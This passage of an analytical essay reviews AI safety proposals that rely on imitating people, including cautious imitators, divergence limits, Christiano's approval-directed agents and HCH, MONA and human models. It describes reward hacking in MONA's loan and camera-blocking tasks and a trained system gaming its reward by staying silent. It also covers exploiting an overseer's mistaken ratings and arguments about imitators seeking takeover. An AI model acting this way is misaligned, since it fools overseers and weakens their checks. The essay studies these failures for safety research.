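With realistic numbers, both limits are too loose to be useful. Suppose there are two actions, the true model starts with a generous weight of 1%, and α is 0.01%. Then *s* is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. The limit on questions allows the machine to ask at every step for about 4.8 quadrillion steps, or 150 million years at one step per second. For a run of 100 steps, the limit on bad events is below 100% only for events whose original probability is less than about one in 10 to the power of 1.6 million.

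The imitator did far better in a simulated travel agency, where it learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients. It had 531,441 candidate models, including the true one. Over 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation at three-eighths of the steps, so it asked at about 4% of those steps. This shows that the method can work much better than its guarantee, at least when the true model is among the candidates.

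The limit on bad events also requires a condition that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call fairness. The world and the demonstrator must react to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. They name realisability and the choice of α as the main weaknesses. To set α well, a developer has to estimate the starting weight of the true model without knowing which model is true.

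### Why a low average error can hide rare disasters

Consider an assistant that handles a manager's correspondence. The table compares how often each of them does two things per request.

| Action | Manager | Imitator | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies a day late | 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2 |
| Sends a client's file to a rival | One in a billion | 1% | 1 point | 10 million |

The two errors add equally to the average difference but have very different consequences. Over 1,000 requests, the manager would have a one-in-a-million chance of leaking a file, while the imitator would almost certainly leak at least one.

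Testing the imitator on the manager's records would barely reveal the problem. The records almost certainly contain no leaks, and the imitator assigns a probability of about 99% to not leaking each time, so its negative log-likelihood is only 0.01 worse per request than a perfect model's. Rare failures are also hard to rule out by observation. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million decisions, a tester needs about three million decisions without one. Each target in the gambling contest had 625 visible choices, and proper behavior in all of them would show only that a model's failure rate was below about 0.5%.

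*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why this kind of error is likely in new situations. An imitator that weighs many models of a person has to give some probability to actions the person would never take, because it hasn't seen enough to rule them out. More data helps with familiar situations, but simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

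The danger increases if developers then train the system to earn rewards while staying close to the imitator. If the imitator has a 1% chance of taking a harmful action, this training can make that action much more common. Cohen and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they trained a language model this way, and they call the results bad but not catastrophic. In theory, an imitator that asks when unsure would avoid the problem, but they could not test one because computing its exact behaviour is intractable.

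### Newer ways to stop or ask

Two recent methods make other assumptions about when a machine should stop or ask. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) considers an imitator that moves to a new environment. The imitator has recordings of the demonstrator's actions in the old environment, but only of the situations the demonstrator passed through in the new one, like dashcam footage without steering data.

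The imitator follows one policy that fits the old recordings and compares it with a small set of others that also fit, called validators. It stops as soon as any validator would act differently. Suppose the developer draws 99 validators and the true demonstrator at random from the same pool. By symmetry, the demonstrator would be the first to disagree at most 1% of the time, so the imitator would usually stop before making a mistake. Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to extend this argument to any demonstrator in the pool.

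For consistent demonstrators, the number of recordings needed does not grow with the length of the run if the total loss has a fixed limit. For demonstrators who vary, halving the error can take at least eight times as many recordings. The guarantees weaken gradually if the demonstrator is not in the pool, an advantage over the method of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. But Goel and colleagues count only the losses before the imitator stops. This omission matters less for a car, which can often pull over safely, than for a surgeon's replacement, which cannot stop halfway through an operation.

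In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) have a machine ask a mentor for help whenever its situation is too different from those it has already asked about. They prove that, even if some errors are irreversible, as the run gets longer the machine's average reward approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero.

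This share falls more slowly when it takes more numbers to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the limit over a million steps is about 32,000 questions if one number is enough and about 530,000 if it takes ten. The proof also assumes that the mentor always acts the same way in the same situation, that the mentor's policy is in a known class, and that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

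### Assumptions that the behavioural evidence puts in doubt

Realisability is the hardest of these assumptions to reconcile with research on people. Ahn and colleagues found that people's lasting differences lie mostly in how they react to particular questions, and that digital twins largely missed these reactions. A list of models built from general traits would therefore probably not include an accurate model of any real person.

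A developer could instead include every computer program, which would cover any demonstrator whose behaviour a program can reproduce. But Cohen, Hutter and Nanda give longer programs exponentially smaller starting weights. If describing a person took just 1,000 bits, about the size of 125 letters of text, the true model would start with a weight of around 10⁻³⁰¹. Because α must be even smaller, *s* would exceed 10¹²⁰⁰.

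Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest raising the true model's weight by first watching the demonstrator. How quickly this works depends on how many wrong models each observation rules out, and it is slow when each wrong model differs from the true one in only one situation. Learning a person's peculiarities is close to this slow case, because how they react to one question often reveals little about how they will react to the next.

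If no model on the list matches the person, the models may also agree on a wrong answer, and the imitator will not ask. All four language models in Schröder and colleagues' experiment reacted too little to the reworded moral scenarios, so their agreement would have been poor evidence that they were right. In the leaked-files example, if every serious model gave the leak a 1% chance, the imitator would leak files 1% of the time without asking.

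The same experiment raises a problem for Plaut and colleagues, because people gave very different judgements of scenarios that looked almost identical. Plaut and colleagues argue that a good description of situations would place such cases far apart, and that the machine needs only a reliable measure of distance. Schröder and colleagues' results suggest that the language models they tested lacked such a measure.

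Fairness is also doubtful, because people behave differently depending on whom they are dealing with. The students in Zhang and colleagues' data, for example, cooperated more with some chatbots than with others. If a client learns that a machine has been writing the manager's letters, both the client and the manager may start to behave differently.

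## What the errors mean for safety plans based on imitating people

Safety plans that rely on human judgement differ in what they need a model to predict. The simplest plan is to build a machine that predicts what its user would do and then does it. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls this machine a copycat in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. A perfect copycat would plot to take over the world only if its user would do so in its position. It only needs to predict the user's next action, and most research on gambles, chess moves and purchases measures how well models do this.

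### Ratings, reflection and staying close

Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents needs a different prediction. *Approval directed agents*, also on Arbital, describes a machine called Arthur with a human overseer called Hugh. For each possible action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything in practice, so he could oversee many machines at once. The imagined Hugh can also spend hours on a choice that Arthur makes in a moment. Arthur may propose actions Hugh would never have thought of, so it has to predict how he would rate them after more thought than any record of him contains.

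Arthur also has to predict how strongly Hugh would object. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. Christiano recommends a very bad rating for crossing an unsafe bridge and only a small penalty for needless caution. If Hugh rated crossing an unsafe bridge −1,000 and stopping at a safe one 0.9, crossing would have an expected rating of about −9 and Arthur would stop. Most data on human choices show which option people preferred but not how bad they thought the other one was.

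A more ambitious plan is to predict what a person would conclude with almost unlimited help. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano imagines a person, Hugh, who answers a question with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer if he had the same machine. Hugh can pass part of the question to this imitation of himself, which can pass part of that to another imitation, and so on. Christiano calls this setup, HCH, the best way he knows to precisely specify a person's enlightened judgement, though he says it has plenty of problems.

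A real system would have to replace the perfect copies with predictions. If each copy consulted three others, four levels deep, the answer would depend on 121 predictions. With 99% accuracy and independent errors, all 121 would be right only 30% of the time. A commenter on Christiano's post objects that the definition may have many solutions, some of them weird. For example, if every copy repeated the next copy's answer, any answer would fit the definition.

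Long reflection may also change the person. Christiano warns that someone who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that they live in a simulation. He considers a few hours at a desk safer and easier to predict.

Cohen and colleagues examine an approach that developers already use with language models: training a system to earn rewards while keeping it close to a model of human conduct. The usual measure of closeness is

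divergence = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*b*)

Here *p* is the probability that the trained system gives to an action, *b* is the probability that the model of human conduct gives to it, and the sum covers all possible actions. In the leaked-files example, the true chance of a leak was one in a billion per request, but the probability was 1% in the model of the manager. A system that always leaks has a divergence of 4.6 from the model and 20.7 from the manager. A limit of 10 on divergence from the model would therefore allow the system to leak every time. Even with a perfect model of the manager, the same limit would allow a leak about half the time, so the limit would have to be much tighter.

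| Proposal | What it needs to predict | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copycat | The person's next action | Many tests, mostly on quick and familiar decisions |
| Approval-directed agent | The person's rating of any action after some thought | Relatives predicting patients' wishes; digital twins |
| HCH | The person's judgement after very long reflection with help | Almost none |
| Staying close to a model of human conduct | The probability of every action, including very rare ones | Average scores, which barely register rare actions |

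### Falling back on the average person

Even with detailed records of a person, models often predict little more than what people in general would do. This is harmless for much of an assistant's work. Hardly anyone would send a client's file to a rival, so an imitator that behaved like the average manager wouldn't either. It might even do better than a manager who skips safety checks that most people make.

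These errors are serious when the person being imitated was chosen for an unusual quality. Suppose a hospital wants a model to copy a pharmacist because she questions doses that most of her colleagues would approve. If she differs from them on 1% of prescriptions, a model that acts like the average pharmacist will match her on the other 99% but approve the doses the hospital wanted it to question.

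An imitator's behavior also depends on how it turns an average into an action. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would steal from an unguarded account. An imitator that always takes the most common action never steals. If it instead chooses actions in proportion to how many people would take them, it steals about once in every 1,000 opportunities, even if the person it imitates would never steal.

### Too little variety

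Under-dispersion makes an imitator safer when the unusual action is harmful, as with theft, but more dangerous when the unusual action is to object. If one accountant in twenty would refuse to sign a misleading report, an imitator that always takes the most common action will sign it.

Consulting simulated copies of several people may not solve this, because the copies may agree too much. If three reviewers each have a 30% chance of noticing a flaw and work independently, at least one of them will notice it 66% of the time. If their copies all respond alike, the chance stays at 30%. Digital twins fall between these two cases because their answers vary, but less than people's do. In HCH, every adviser is by design a copy of the same person, so they all share that person's blind spots.

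### Too much rationality

Language models tend to expect people to be more rational than they are. An imitator with this fault would make fewer careless mistakes than the person it imitates, which is often welcome. The fault may even help an approval-directed agent, because the agent is supposed to predict what Hugh would say after careful thought, and that could be more rational than his first reaction.

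But some behaviour that looks irrational is a form of restraint. In the vaccination scenario, many people refuse to cause harm by acting, even to prevent a larger risk, but most of the language models rarely refused. People disagree on moral grounds about whether this reluctance is a mistake, but a machine without it would be quicker to accept a plan that hurts some people to help a larger number.

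Overestimating the overseer is also risky when a machine depends on him to check its work. If Arthur, the machine, expects Hugh, its overseer, to notice every flaw in a contract, it may send him the contract without pointing out the clause he is likely to miss.

### New situations

The most dangerous of these errors is failure on new tasks, because the decisions with the highest stakes often have few precedents. Cohen and Hutter argue that good imitators would still not cause the worst outcome, human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would let humanity die out. A machine that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anyone.

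This is a strong argument against expecting an accurate imitator to seek such power. It applies less to an imitator that already has abilities no person has ever had, since there are no records of what people do with them. Even an accurate imitator might be unsafe, because humans themselves may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, as a commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* worries.

More data on the person may not help much. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised imitator that considers every possible computer program as a model of the person. For any program that behaves well, a variant makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, then does whatever earns the most reward. Both programs fit the person's record equally well, so the only thing that counts against the variant is its greater length.

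The imitator halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so if the change took only 14 bits to describe, the variant would have 1/16,384 of the original's weight. A system trained for reward could then adopt the variant's behaviour at a divergence of about 9.7, just under a limit of 10. A real change would take more bits to describe, but the divergence needed would not grow with the amount of data or the length of the run.

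Their experiment with a language model shows a mild version of this. Mixtral, an open-weight model, wrote a student's replies. The system they were training played the teacher and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Over a whole conversation, the system's divergence from what Mixtral would have written as the teacher could not exceed 10 or 20. The system learned to stay silent much of the time. The student then often stayed silent too, and an empty reply from the student earned the system a neutral 0.5 out of 1.

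A system with a divergence of 10 from Mixtral can always do something that Mixtral predicts in only one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". The system therefore stayed close to the model of human behavior but probably moved much further from how people actually behave. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated Mixtral's original teaching above the system's 85% of the time with a divergence limit of 10 and 89% of the time with a limit of 20.

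Longer conversations didn't reduce the problem. The system used most of its allowed divergence in the first few replies, and staying silent after that added almost none. The average divergence per word can therefore be low even when behaviour has changed permanently.

### Removing a person's inconsistency

A model that always takes a person's most likely action removes their random variation. Goldberg's models of clinical psychologists were slightly more accurate than the psychologists for this reason. Whether removing the variation makes a model safer depends on how often the person is right. If a manager correctly rejects one kind of fraudulent invoice 90% of the time, the model will reject it every time. If she wrongly approves another kind 60% of the time, the model will approve all of those.

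This consistency could help an attacker, who can resend a request that got past the imitator and expect the same result, whereas a person might become suspicious. Some of people's inconsistency comes from second thoughts. A manager who approves a plan on Monday may reread it and withdraw her approval on Tuesday, but an imitator that predicts only her first answer wouldn't provide that protection.

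### Christiano's case against mimicry

Christiano considers the copycat approach seriously flawed because machines and people have different abilities. He gives the example of a person who stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The robot therefore imitates the person better by knocking the blocks over every time, which matches the person 5% of the time, than by stacking them slowly, which the person never does.

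The divergence formula leads to the same conclusion. Failing every time gives a divergence of 3.0 from the demonstrator, while any chance of stacking slowly makes the divergence infinite, because the demonstrator never does that. The closest imitation therefore always fails, even though stacking slowly would be useful.

This objection applies less to writing, since a language model can produce any sentence a person could. It still applies where the work requires skill. A model that can't find a mathematician's proof may be able to write a convincing failed attempt. Christiano's fallback is to maximise something, such as a person's score for how well the machine achieved the intended behaviour. But that gives up the promise that the machine will never do anything its user wouldn't.

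### Searching for high ratings

An agent that picks the action with the highest predicted rating will tend to pick one that the model overrates. Suppose every available action deserves a 5 out of 10, and the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest predicted rating will average about 6.5 among ten actions, 7.5 among 100 and 8.9 among 10,000. Searching through more actions raises the predicted rating of the chosen one, but its true rating is still 5. A model can therefore predict ratings accurately for typical actions and still be badly wrong about the ones the agent selects.

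Christiano raises a similar problem with Hugh's own mistakes. Hugh might give a high rating to an action he doesn't understand, and an agent that maximised his approval could find it. Christiano proposes making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too. Hugh would not approve of a search for ways to fool him, so the agent would not carry one out. This requires accurate predictions about many small internal steps, which people have much less experience judging than finished work.

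In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steven Byrnes defends part of this idea with a human example. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest, but as soon as Alex thinks of that plan, Alex imagines Hugh disapproving of it. Similarly, a machine that judged its plans by the overseer's present values would reject a plan to brainwash him, even if he would approve afterwards.

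Byrnes leaves two problems open. The machine might evaluate billions or trillions of plans, so it would need a learned stand-in for the overseer, which may differ from the real person. The stand-in would also have to judge ideas that the overseer doesn't understand, such as a new approach to nanotechnology. One commenter adds that if imagined approval drifts away from what is actually good, nothing corrects it. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the idea leads to a workable plan. People show that imagined disapproval can influence a mind, but they also deceive those they admire.

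### Tests with artificial overseers

The closest experiments on approval use artificial overseers. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests a training method related to Christiano's proposal. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so a system can learn a series of steps that together cheat the scoring. The method in *MONA* rewards each action only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later.

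In one task, a language model summarised invented loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. In one example, it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. When trained with MONA, it did not use nationality and scored about as well as possible without it.

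The hints came back when the researchers changed how they calculated approval. They had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision from the summary, and rewarded the summary according to the result. Approval then depended on outcomes rather than on whether the step looked sensible beforehand. This is a warning about Christiano's suggestion to give the imagined Hugh the benefit of hindsight.

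In another task, a program moved boxes on a small grid and could cheat by blocking a camera to score twice. The researchers added random errors to the approval, and the program could still learn to do the task honestly. But with larger errors it had to plan further ahead to succeed, and when it planned too far ahead, it cheated again. Random errors are also an easier test than the errors of language models, which often follow a pattern that a search could exploit. MONA doesn't remove the incentive to exploit such errors within a single step.

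In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the exact approval in the grid task with learned approval, calculated as the difference between two simple models' predictions. One model predicted whether an action was part of the intended behaviour, and the other predicted whether it was part of cheating.

| Training | Cheating | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
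| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. That run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and the program failed at nearly everything, so it had little chance to cheat. With longer training, it might succeed or cheat.

Neither study predicted the judgement of a real person. A direct test would train a model on one person's ratings of proposed actions, then let an agent search for the actions with the highest predicted ratings. The person would rate those actions alongside some chosen at random. If the model overrated the agent's choices much more than the random ones, the search would be exploiting the model's errors. The person should also rate some actions again after several hours of thought, because Christiano's proposal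 requires that kind of judgement.

### Systems that contain models of people

Better predictions of people can also create risks. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant ask how far to trust an AI's design for a city's transit system. If the AI knows a lot about transport and little about people, a design that looks good to human reviewers probably is good. If it also has a detailed model of what people approve of, the design may look good because the AI fitted it to the reviewers' preferences. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, so that a high mark is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

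They also expect bugs to be worse in a system that models human preferences, for example if a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of its objective. OpenAI made this mistake while fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to produce it. A system without a model of human ratings would not have had this target. An accurate model of people also makes it easier for a system to manipulate them.

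Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that human models are hard to avoid. A useful machine needs information about what people want, and even a transit problem contains information about its users. Their argument is a reason to keep some reviewers, tests or measurements outside the system. Doing so is especially difficult with an approval-directed agent, because the person who would check its work is the person it has learned to predict.

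They see a smaller risk that predicting goal-directed people could produce a goal-directed process inside the machine. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger makes the related argument that a model that imitates human decisions well will probably learn something like the planning that produces them, and that this planning could come to serve aims of its own.

Cohen and Hutter reject this argument and several like it, including one from Eliezer Yudkowsky. He supposes that an imitator contains a process that chooses what to pay attention to in order to predict well. This process might try to take over the world to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that the process's choices have only ever affected the calculation it is part of. The simplest view it could learn is that they affect nothing else, so it would have no reason to make plans for the outside world.

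Cohen and Hutter's reply applies to machines trained only to imitate. Today's leading language models also learn from rewards, so the reply doesn't cover them even if it is right.

### The right kind of error

Since no model of a person will be perfect, one response is to control the direction of its errors. An imitator should underestimate the chance that the person would take a harmful action. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's cautious imitator does this by using the lowest probability that any of its plausible models gives. They prove that, if the true model is among these, any system within a given divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the real person. They describe the change as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

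The same idea could apply to ratings. Suppose Arthur predicts a 6 for a familiar action, with a typical error of 0.2, and an 8 for an unfamiliar one, with a typical error of 1.5. If it subtracts twice the typical error from each, the familiar action scores 5.6 and the unfamiliar one 5.0, so it chooses the familiar one. This makes it harder for a search to exploit uncertain predictions, but it also rules out some good unfamiliar actions.

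An imitator can be less accurate about the person and still be safe, but only if it can detect the situations in which it might be wrong and act cautiously in them. Comparing several models won't reveal these situations if the models all make the same mistake.

Christiano gives a different reason for tolerating errors. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, he argues, Arthur would do lazy work but not turn against him. A machine that pursued a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, might have a reason to hide the mistake. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes a similar case for AI systems of intermediate ability. It accepts that strange motives could be catastrophic in very powerful systems or unfamiliar situations, but finds this less worrying because developers don't need to build machines that pursue long-term goals.

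Both arguments are more convincing for a machine that compares a few ordinary options than for one that searches through millions. A rough model of Hugh is enough to predict that he would object to being killed, but predicting what he would think of a complicated financial plan that would ruin him in ten years requires a much better one.

For high-stakes decisions, Christiano recommends that Hugh sometimes make Arthur consult him in person, even when Arthur has predicted his answer correctly. Arthur would then also consult him when it was wrongly confident that it knew what he wanted.
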